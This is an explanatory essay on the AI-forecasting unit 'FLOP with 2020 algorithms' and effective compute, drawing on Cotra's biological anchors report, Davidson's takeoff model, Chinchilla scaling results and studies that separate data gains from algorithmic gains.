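# What "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" means in AI forecasting

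## What is a FLOP with 2020 algorithms?

A FLOP with 2020 algorithms is a unit that some forecasters use to measure the computation needed to train an AI system. A training run's size in this unit is the amount of computation that developers would have needed to get the same result with 2020 methods, whatever methods they actually used. The unit appears mostly in forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. For example, in her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 architectures and algorithms, according to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

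Forecasters want a unit like this because AI developers improve their systems both by using more computation for training and by finding methods that get more out of each operation. A count of operations leaves out the better methods, so two systems from different years can have the same count and perform very differently. Measuring each system by how many operations it would take to match its performance with 2020 methods puts both on one scale, and forecasters can then ask when the field will reach a given point on it.

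### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce the model's errors. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process.

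This total can be confused with FLOP per second, which measures hardware speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Forecasters usually write large totals as 1e25, meaning a one followed by 25 zeros. A training run of 1e25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 of these chips a week at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

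Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so 1e26 is one order of magnitude more than 1e25. Both are realistic amounts of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 1e25 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP.

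Even a plain FLOP count depends on conventions. In the documentation for its database of models, Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add step as two FLOP and doesn't adjust for the precision of the numbers. Two people who agree on the conventions and have the records of a training run should get nearly the same total, but it isn't obvious that they would if they were measuring FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

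### Reaching the same performance with less

More training compute generally produces a better model, provided that the developers spend it sensibly on a larger model and more data. The relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. The error is usually the "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts data such as the next piece of a text. Heim and Koessler note that lower loss tends to go along with better capabilities, though the match is imperfect.

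A scaling law applies to a particular way of training models. If researchers find a better way, the curve shifts, and the same performance takes less compute. Researchers can therefore measure progress in methods by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how much computation it took to train different image-recognition systems to the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system that set off much of the modern interest in neural networks. The paper's version of AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. EfficientNet, from 2019, matched this with 44 times less computation, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

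The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines efficiency the same way and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. GPT-5 is more efficient than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it performs better on a range of tests, even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5.

The word "algorithms" in "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" is imprecise. Epoch AI writes in a newsletter essay on software progress that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. "Methods" is a safer word for everything the unit covers, though it doesn't specify what that includes.

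### Effective compute

Once there is a number for the efficiency of methods, it is a short step to combine it with the number of operations. The result is effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency of the methods

Physical training compute is the ordinary count of FLOP. The efficiency of the methods is measured relative to a base year, whose methods have an efficiency of 1 by definition. If the base year is 2020, effective compute is measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes this as adjusting the count because each real FLOP becomes "more potent" as algorithms improve. Tom Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, also multiplies physical compute by the efficiency of the methods.

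Suppose that a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The run's effective compute is

1e25 × 10 = 1e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

In orders of magnitude, the multiplication becomes addition, so 25 for the physical compute plus 1 for the methods gives 26. A developer who used 1e26 FLOP with 2020 methods would have the same effective compute, as would one who used 1e24 FLOP with methods 100 times as efficient as those of 2020. If the unit works as intended, all three models should perform about equally well.

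Forecasters often run the calculation in the other direction, starting from the compute needed to train a system that meets the forecast's target. If this training requirement is 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, developers whose methods are a thousand times as efficient as those of 2020 would need only 1e27 physical FLOP. As methods improve, the number of physical operations needed falls, but the requirement measured with 2020 algorithms stays the same. The unit is convenient mainly because a forecaster can estimate the requirement once and treat all later progress in methods as an addition to the supply of effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains the growth of that supply with a simple case in which new methods halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every year. Effective compute then doubles every year, even for a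 developer whose physical compute does not change.

Growth in hardware budgets and growth in efficiency multiply, so their combined effect can be very large. *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) found that the physical compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied that figure by 25, their estimate of the efficiency gain from better methods over the same period, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They presented this result as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

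The choice of 2020 is a convention. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which forecasts transformative AI, uses 2023 as its base year. If 2023 methods were, say, four times as efficient as 2020 methods, the run in the example would be unchanged but would count as 2.5e25 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Recent forecasts still use the concept. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update*, for example, states the training requirement for its milestones in effective compute.

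### A training run that never happened

The figure of 1e26 in the example does not describe any training run that took place. The developer's chips performed 1e25 operations, and the developer paid for 1e25. The other 9e25 never happened on any machine. What the figure gives is the cost of a different run, in which somebody sets out to match the new model with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's newsletter puts it the same way: to reach the new level of capability with the older method, "we would've needed" more compute, by a factor equal to the efficiency gain. (The essay adds that one factor is enough only if the curves for the two methods run parallel.)

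The older run in this example is at least feasible, since developers have probably already used more than 1e26 FLOP on single models. But they have little reason to use that much compute on outdated methods, so the comparison is rarely observed. The AlexNet study could measure its factor of 44 because the older method had already reached the target level, so both sides of the comparison were real runs. When a forecast's target is something that only newer methods have achieved, or that no methods have achieved yet, the compute needed for the older run has to be extrapolated. Hernandez and Brown suggested using scaling laws to estimate how far one would have had to scale up older models to match current ones.

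A figure in FLOP with 2020 algorithms has a definite value only when the forecaster has specified a set of methods, a level of performance, and a hypothetical scenario in which someone uses those methods to reach that level.

A calendar year alone doesn't specify the methods, because some laboratories have better methods than others in any given year. The choice of methods can matter a good deal. Hernandez and Brown compared the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, with two older machine translation systems. The Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match Seq2Seq, but only 9 times less to match GNMT, which came later. These two figures differ in the performance target as well as the older method, because each target was the older system's own performance.

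Heim and Koessler stress that effective compute is a relative measure, which has no value until someone chooses how to measure performance. A model could have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 as judged by loss on test data, but the multiple might be different if judged by a mathematics or programming exam. Loss changes smoothly with compute and is easy to measure, but it doesn't directly measure what people care about. Tests of practical ability come closer, but their scores can jump suddenly. A forecast of transformative AI uses an even more practical target, the ability to transform the economy, and nobody has yet observed a model reaching it.

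Readers can easily overlook the hypothetical behind the term, in which someone has the methods of 2020 and far more computation than anyone had that year. It matters what else they are allowed to do. Hernandez and Brown, who used 2012 as their base year, allowed their imaginary developers more compute, the larger models and extra data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped that version because nobody could observe the answer.

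### The comparison with constant prices

Economists make a similar adjustment. When a country's output rises in money terms, part of the rise may come only from higher prices. To remove that part, statisticians can value each year's goods and services at the prices of a single base year. The Australian Bureau of Statistics describes these constant-price estimates in *Year Book Australia, 2007*.

If a shop sells ten lamps in 2025 at 3 dollars each, it takes in 30 dollars. If the same lamp cost 5 dollars in 2020, the sale comes to 50 dollars at 2020 prices. No customer paid 50 dollars, but the figure is still meaningful and useful. In the AI case, performance corresponds to the lamps and computation to the money. Better algorithms act like falling prices. The developer in the earlier example used 1e25 FLOP on a model that would have needed 1e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Heim and Koessler similarly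 think that a standard measure of effective compute could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, perhaps with a fixed basket of tests in place of a basket of goods.

Statisticians are wary of using one base year's prices over long periods. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, describes such series as easy to understand but not best practice when the structure of the economy changes. It recommends updating the base year and linking the resulting shorter series.

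The comparison with prices also fails in one respect, because transformative AI did not exist in 2020. Somebody could have recorded the price of a lamp that year, but a forecaster who uses this unit has to estimate how much compute transformative AI would have required with 2020 algorithms. Price statistics have a similar, known difficulty with new products, which have no earlier price to record.

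This leaves open whether the counterfactual is specified precisely enough for two careful forecasters to mean the same quantity by "FLOP with 2020 algorithms", and whether that quantity is finite. Davidson's framework assumes that it is finite, meaning that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020. But Hernandez and Brown had already warned that a comparison with much older methods can produce "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". The older methods might also stop improving before they reach the target, in which case no amount of compute would be enough and forecasters would have no number to give.

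## How do the forecasts that use the unit define it?

Davidson built his 2023 forecast on Cotra's 2020 report, and later forecasters have borrowed from both. They all state a training requirement relative to the methods of a base year, but they use different targets, base years and ways of estimating the requirement.

### Cotra's 2020 training requirement

Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would count as transformative AI once many copies were at work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview about the report, she defined "transformative" as making the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubled in about two and a half years instead of 25. She also asked what it would take to train such a model "today", so the base year applies to the target as well as the methods. The model has to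 transform the economy of 2020, not a later one that weaker AI has already changed.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines the "2020 training computation requirements" as the minimum number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 algorithms and architectures (neural network designs). Cotra's probability distribution for this number spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

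Since nobody had a transformative model to measure, she started from biology. She considered six hypotheses, or "anchors", each of which ties the requirement to some quantity such as the computing power of the human brain or the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Three of the six, which she calls the neural network hypotheses, together get 65% of her probability. They all assume that a transformative model would do roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and that it would need about as much training data as one would expect from the neural networks of 2020. The formula is

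training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model, in FLOP per subjective second. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Without this adjustment, a model that did a thousand times as much computation per second as a brain would seem to need a thousand times as much compute to run, even if it also read a thousand times as fast.

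H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds a model has to act before its performance can be judged. Each such stretch counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its horizon is very short. A model that plays the strategy video game StarCraft might get feedback only when a ten-minute game ends in a win or a loss. Natural selection has the longest horizon of the three, because an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it reproduced.

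The rest of the formula gives the number of data points. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. Cotra's central estimate of α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

Her report includes a worked example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size that has 3e9 parameters and uses 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the model needs 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10 data points. Multiplying the number of data points by the horizon and the FLOP per subjective second gives about 2e25 FLOP, which she prices at 200 million dollars.

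For a transformative model, she puts F at about 1e16 and P at about 3e14. The horizon is her biggest source of uncertainty, so she splits it into three ranges and treats each as a separate hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Horizon (subjective time) | Median horizon | Median requirement, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
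| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |

The medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, six of which come directly from the horizon. Of the remaining 35%, Cotra gives 10 percentage points to the possibility that every anchor is too low and divides the rest among the other three anchors, including the evolution anchor at about 1e41 FLOP.

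### Where 2020 enters the calculation

The base year enters the formula only through the values Cotra chose for its terms, most visibly F.

Cotra takes the human brain to perform about 1e15 FLOP per second, a figure from a separate report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The simplest argument for it is that the brain has very roughly 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP. But she estimates that a transformative model would need 1e16 FLOP per second to run, ten times as much. She explained the difference to Filan as the result of two adjustments. The model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, which might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude. But things that people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than what evolution has produced. Cameras are bulkier than eyes and more expensive to make,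 and solar panels capture sunlight better than leaves but are far more expensive to manufacture. Together, the adjustments give a model ten times the size of the brain "if we had to do it in 2020", and the second adjustment shrinks as designs improve.

This judgement affects the training requirement through both compute and data, because a model that takes more compute to run also has more parameters, and more parameters require more data. Cotra notes that raising F by one order of magnitude raises the training requirement by about two (exactly 1.8 when α is 0.8). If she had judged 2020 architectures to be ten times less efficient, her three medians would have been about 60 times higher.

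It isn't clear how much this number depends on the state of machine learning in 2020. A comparison of solar panels with leaves contains no information about machine learning. A forecaster could have made the same comparison in 2000, arrived at a similar penalty, and called the result "FLOP with 2000 algorithms", even though methods improved a great deal over the next 20 years. Cotra does make one check that depends on the state of the field. Her framework implies that the best models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she thought this didn't clearly conflict with what they could do. This test is loose, since it's hard to say whether a program that plays StarCraft is smarter than a bee, and it would not catch a tenfold error.

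The other terms are more firmly tied to the base year. Cotra converted F to a number of parameters using the ratio she saw in existing networks, most of which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She combined this with a guess, based on human speech, reading and reaction times, that a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. She acknowledged that the ratio isn't a law. Google's GShard, already published when she wrote, uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any one input. The constants K and α also rest partly on how much data existing models needed. The requirement is therefore in large part an extrapolation from networks researchers were training in 2020 to a vastly larger one.

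The horizon is harder to assign to a year. Cotra lists several ways researchers might shorten it, such as rewarding a model for each sensible step instead of waiting for the final outcome, or training it on short pieces of reasoning and chaining them together. She expected that using these tricks fully would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so they were more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She writes that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable in later years. The current version has one set of probabilities for the horizon and a separate allowance for improving algorithms. If a new training technique shortens the horizon from hours to seconds, it's unclear whether the 2020 requirement was low all along or the technique counts as progress since 2020. The choice could change the estimate of the 2020 requirement by a factor of about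 3,000, the gap between the medium and short medians.

Cotra gives the imagined researchers a few years to develop techniques beyond those published by 2020. When she considers whether they could design a network as compact as the human genome, she asks whether they could do it "given ~2-5 years of trying", and refers back to the definition of technical difficulty in the first part of her report. She uses the same period when she asks whether they could get a large model to learn from far less data than usual. "2020 algorithms" therefore means the methods of 2020 plus whatever a few years of work would add. She also assumes that the researchers have the data and training environments they need.

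Cotra's one piece of direct evidence about the requirement was that nobody had met it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars to train. She reasoned that if that much computation had been enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the upper end. The argument applies only to 2020, and she points out that the requirement for a later year could well fall below 1e23 as algorithms improve. Even for 2020, the argument is a little weaker than it looks, because companies might have managed more with another two to five years of trying.

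Cotra's dates have held up less well than her definition. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she moved her median year for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a forecast centred on the 2050s as no longer plausible. A wrong date doesn't by itself mean that the 2020 requirement was wrong, because the date also depends on how fast chips get cheaper, how much developers spend and how quickly methods improve. A forecaster who underestimates any of these will expect transformative AI too late.

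### Davidson's assumption

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy is about the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily perform all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year. Davidson calls the end point AGI. Because it is a more demanding target than Cotra's, he uses her distribution but shifts it up by one order of magnitude.

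Cotra reached her definition while estimating a number, whereas Davidson states his as the opening assumption of a framework. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. In a footnote, he specifies his assumption that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI if they were "given ~2-5 years to experiment with the new quantity of compute" and to design a training run.

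The period is the same as Cotra's, but the wording is more specific about what the experts do in that time. They experiment at a scale that no one had access to in 2020, so they can discover what goes wrong in very large models and fix it before the final training run. The footnote gives no figure for the number of experts or the computation their experiments use. The requirement covers only the training run, so in principle the experiments could use more computation than the run itself.

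After this, Davidson needs only one number to describe progress in methods, which he calls software. It is the efficiency term in the formula for effective compute. He splits the other term, physical compute, into price and spending:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Suppose that over some period software doubles, a dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and developers triple their spending. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. For continuous growth, the three growth rates add. The unit is useful to Davidson because it lets him model research on algorithms, research on chips, and investment separately, then combine them into a single total to compare with the requirement.

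His best guess for that requirement is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and 1e32 for AI that can perform 20% of them. He calls the difference between the two the effective FLOP gap. Here it is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

Davidson's forecast depends heavily on the training requirement. He ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn from ranges he considered reasonable, and the median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. When he replaced the distribution for the training requirement with one centred on 1e31, the median moved to about 2034. He also ranks the training requirement as the most important parameter for the speed of the transition.

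Davidson also describes a complication that Cotra's formula does not include. Developers can often improve an AI's performance by letting it think for longer, such as by having it write many answers and pick the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and then choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that by the time anyone could train an AGI, there would be enough hardware to run about ten trillion copies of it, so developers would have plenty of computation for this. He thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, or possibly more. A training requirement of 1e36 therefore has a definite meaning only for a given amount of thinking time. Davidson defines the 1e36 figure for an AI that doesn't use extra thinking time to make up for less training,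 and models that substitution separately.

All this assumes that algorithmic progress "merely reduces" an amount of compute that would already have been sufficient in 2020, which he lists first among the framework's notable assumptions and limitations. He adds that in this framework developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up approaches within the current machine learning paradigm, not by discovering new ones. When he sets out the best case for a slow transition, he lists the need for new paradigms among the bottlenecks he has left out.

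Davidson also acknowledges that the framework has terms for software and compute but none for data or training environments. It therefore cannot represent a target that the experts of 2020 could not reach for lack of suitable data. He suggests that a fuller framework might define a gap in both compute and data, which developers could cross with more of either. That framework would need a different unit, because FLOP alone could not measure a project's progress across the gap.

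### Later forecasts and other base years

The website for Davidson's model gives the same median requirement, 1e36, in FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The difference is small in practice. Davidson assumes that software for training AGI doubles in efficiency every two and a half years, which would make 2022 methods 1.7 times as efficient as those of 2020. Even if efficiency doubled every year, the factor would be only four, and the requirement is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Strictly speaking, though, the two labels describe experts with different knowledge, so the number should have changed with the year.

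The base year matters more when readers compare forecasts by different people. Matthew Barnett has put the requirement at 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which appears to be four orders of magnitude below Davidson's estimate. Part of that gap comes from the unit. If, for example, methods became ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2023, Barnett's figure would be 1e33 in Davidson's unit, and the gap would shrink to three orders of magnitude. Some of the rest could come from different targets, since an AI that transforms the economy may be easier to train than one that can perform every cognitive task.

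Other forecasters keep Davidson's product but give the base year less prominence. GATE and the AI Futures Project's model, for example, both simply use effective compute. The scale still needs a base year, but if a forecaster measures both the requirement and the supply on the same scale, changing the year multiplies both by the same factor and doesn't change the predicted date. This holds only if a single factor converts one year's FLOP into another's.

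A later update of Davidson's model, which shortens "effective FLOP" to eFLOP, keeps 2022 as the base year but estimates the requirement differently. It starts from models trained by late 2024. One of them took about 3e25 physical FLOP, which counts as about 5e26 eFLOP because methods had been improving roughly threefold a year. The best models of the time come out at around 1e27 eFLOP. The update assumes that these models could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then uses Davidson's estimates of how much more effective compute full automation would take. The result is 2e32 eFLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the original 1e36.

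This calculation uses evidence from recent models, not from the brain or a team of experts from 2022. The base year enters only when the forecaster multiplies the models' physical compute by the efficiency gained since 2022. Cotra had to judge what the methods of her base year could achieve at enormous scale, because her number was directly about them. This estimate is easier to check against new models as they appear. But "2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms" still sounds like a claim about what someone could have done in 2022, and the calculation supports that reading only if the efficiency gains measured on existing models hold at a scale millions of times larger. The forecaster acknowledges that they might not, and that better algorithms may not act as a multiplier on compute at all.

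## What does the counterfactual hold fixed at its base year?

A forecaster estimating what someone could have done with 2020 methods has to decide which parts of a training run stay as they were in 2020. The amount of compute changes, but the imagined developers also need a model design, a rule for setting the model's size and training length, training text, and further training to make the model useful. They may also want the model to reason at length before it answers. Developers have improved all of these since 2020, and it isn't clear how many of them the word "algorithms" covers.

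On a strict reading, someone scales up a recipe published by 2020 without improving it. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's unit, which refers to 2020 "architectures and algorithms", suggests something like this. Cotra and Davidson both specify a looser reading, in which the experts of 2020 receive the compute and have two to five years to work out how to use it. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines an even looser version, in which computers become a trillion times faster in 2016 and the whole field has five years to respond.

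### Architecture and optimizer

The strict reading freezes both the architecture and the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters), which are what most people would mean by algorithms. For language models, that means roughly a Transformer trained with an optimizer called Adam. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws for the Transformer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and they trained most of their models with Adam. OpenAI's GPT-3, released later that year, was a much larger Transformer of the same general kind.

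GShard's "mixture-of-experts" design, which leaves most parameters idle for any one input, is a borderline case because it was public in 2020 but GPT-3 didn't use it. It counts as a 2020 method if the base year includes the best published ideas, but not if it includes only what leading developers normally did. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that the design makes training two or three times as efficient.

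Scaling up also causes engineering problems. Kaplan and colleagues ran short of memory on models above a billion parameters and had to switch to a different optimizer for them. A run of 1e30 FLOP would be about three million times larger than GPT-3's, so its developers would need many more changes of this kind. If the strict reading excludes those changes, the run might fail for engineering reasons that have little to do with what the methods could learn. But if it includes any change that keeps a run from failing, the imagined developers would get a good part of the progress they are supposed to lack, because much of the work on model design since 2020 has gone into making larger runs possible.

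Some improvements make operations cheaper without changing how many a run needs, so they don't raise the problem. Byrnes mentions FlashAttention, a way of organising calculations on a chip, which made some training setups about three times as fast. A developer who uses it pays less for the same number of FLOP. The gain belongs in the price of compute, so a forecaster who also counts it as a better algorithm will count it twice.

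### The split between model size and data

With a fixed amount of compute, developers can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For an ordinary Transformer the trade-off is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the pieces into which developers cut text. (A token averaged about 0.7 words in Kaplan and colleagues' data.) GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3e23 FLOP.

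Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that model and data should grow at the same rate, so each would be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and did better on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, is still the usual rule of thumb, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

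It's hard to say whether this correction counts as a new method. It changes two numbers in the recipe and requires no new algorithm, so anyone in 2020 could have trained a smaller model for longer. But the published advice was to do otherwise, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that GPT-3 and Google's later PaLM both stayed close to it. A strict reading of "2020 algorithms" should therefore include the mistake, which by that paper's estimate made developers use about two to four times as much compute as they needed at the scales of the time.

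Whether the loose reading includes the correction depends on how soon researchers with more compute would have noticed the error. The error came partly from the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it during a run so that the model settles by the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule and one number of tokens for all their models. When they read off a model's loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a shorter run with its own schedule. As a result, small compute budgets seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had tried various schedules and concluded that they made little difference to fully trained models, so they had no obvious reason to look again.

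Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. Hoffmann and colleagues did train more than 400 models, but one of their methods compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, the largest of which was 3e21 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. A laboratory that could afford GPT-3 could probably have afforded that comparison too, if it had seen a reason to make it. Extra compute wouldn't have given researchers that reason, so those who suddenly had more of it might well have begun with a badly proportioned model.

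They would probably have found the error soon. Someone with 1e30 FLOP could set aside a ten-thousandth of it for experiments and run the largest of those comparisons 30,000 times. Real researchers found the error in just over two years without the extra compute, which is near the short end of the period Cotra and Davidson allow. On the loose reading, Chinchilla's split almost certainly counts as a 2020 method.

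The Chinchilla result is an easy case, though, because finding it took only measurement. Researchers disagree about how much else a small group with plenty of resources would find. Byrnes quotes a 2018 claim by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years. Others think there are a great many separate improvements and that finding them takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes leans towards Christiano's view, except on new paradigms, but says he is far from an expert on language models.

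Compute helps with some discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two recent language models and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that took significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Epoch also notes that other ideas may be worth using only on large models. Researchers with vast compute could quickly test which ideas work at large scale, but they would still have to think of the ideas first.

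The length of the period also matters. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which generate a long chain of reasoning before answering. If the experts of 2020 made as much progress in five years as the real field did, reasoning models would also count as a 2020 method.

A forecaster also has to use the same reading throughout a calculation. Suppose that training would take 1e31 FLOP with the recipes published in 2020, and that a few years of work would have made those recipes ten times as efficient. The training requirement is then 1e31 FLOP on the strict reading and 1e30 on the loose one. If current methods are 100 times as efficient as the published recipes, developers now need 1e31 / 100 = 1e29 physical FLOP. Dividing the loose requirement by 100 gives 1e28, a tenth of the correct figure, because it counts the first few years of progress twice.

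Davidson's Open Philanthropy report is open to this error, since it allows two to five years of experiments and also counts all software progress from 2020 onwards. He writes that software efficiency is already doubling roughly once a year. At that rate, the overlap is a factor of 4 to 32, which is small compared with the many orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the requirement. If efficiency tripled every year, the overlap would be a factor of 9 to about 240.

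### Training data

The best split between model size and data also depends on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' results, cites evidence that developers with better text should use fewer tokens per parameter. A forecaster who wants to hold 2020 tuning fixed therefore also has to state an assumption about data quality.

The data may matter more than the algorithms. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers it plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of the measured "algorithmic" gains in language models. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment meant to separate the effects of data and algorithms. They took a public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public text dataset for each of the same years. The oldest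 dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consists of pages that a trained classifier selected from scrapes of the whole web as most likely to improve a model.

The researchers trained small models on combinations of these and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They reported each result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute would have to increase to match the newer one's performance. With 1e19 FLOP of training compute, the newer text gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7.

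The separate gains from data (12 times) and from recipes (3.7 times) can't be multiplied to get the total gain. Their product is 44, but when the researchers changed the text and the recipe together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. So a forecaster can't find the gain from algorithms by dividing the total gain by 12 to remove the contribution of data. That would give a factor of 1.25, but the recipes alone gave 3.7.

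The experiment was also tiny, using about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The researchers warn that clean text may help small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity to spare for junk. They also think the newer recipes may be valuable mainly because they make very large runs workable, which an experiment on this scale wouldn't detect. The gains also depend on the choice of tests, and the researchers could tune only a few settings. I would not apply 12.0 or 3.7 to a transformative model, but in this experiment the choice of whether to freeze the data changes the answer far more than most of the borderline cases in architecture do.

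Freezing the data isn't straightforward either. Many of the pages in the newer collections were already on the web in 2020, but the software that selects them has improved. The strict reading excludes this software if it counts as a method, but if its output counts as data, the output is excluded only if the data are frozen. Other data did not exist in any form in 2020. Forethought describes reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for its AI. Researchers given five years from 2020 could have hired bankers too, but Cotra's and Davidson's wording refers only to time and compute.

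The amount of text is a more basic problem. On the loose reading, the researchers would have discovered the right ratio of tokens to parameters but would not have had enough text to use it. If the training requirement is 1e30 FLOP and the developers use Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6 × N × D gives a model with about 90 trillion parameters and 1.8 quadrillion training tokens. That is 6,000 times as much text as GPT-3 used and about 80,000 times as much as Kaplan and colleagues' whole collection. It is also more than 100 times the 15.5 trillion tokens that a commenter on Byrnes's essay gives for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025.

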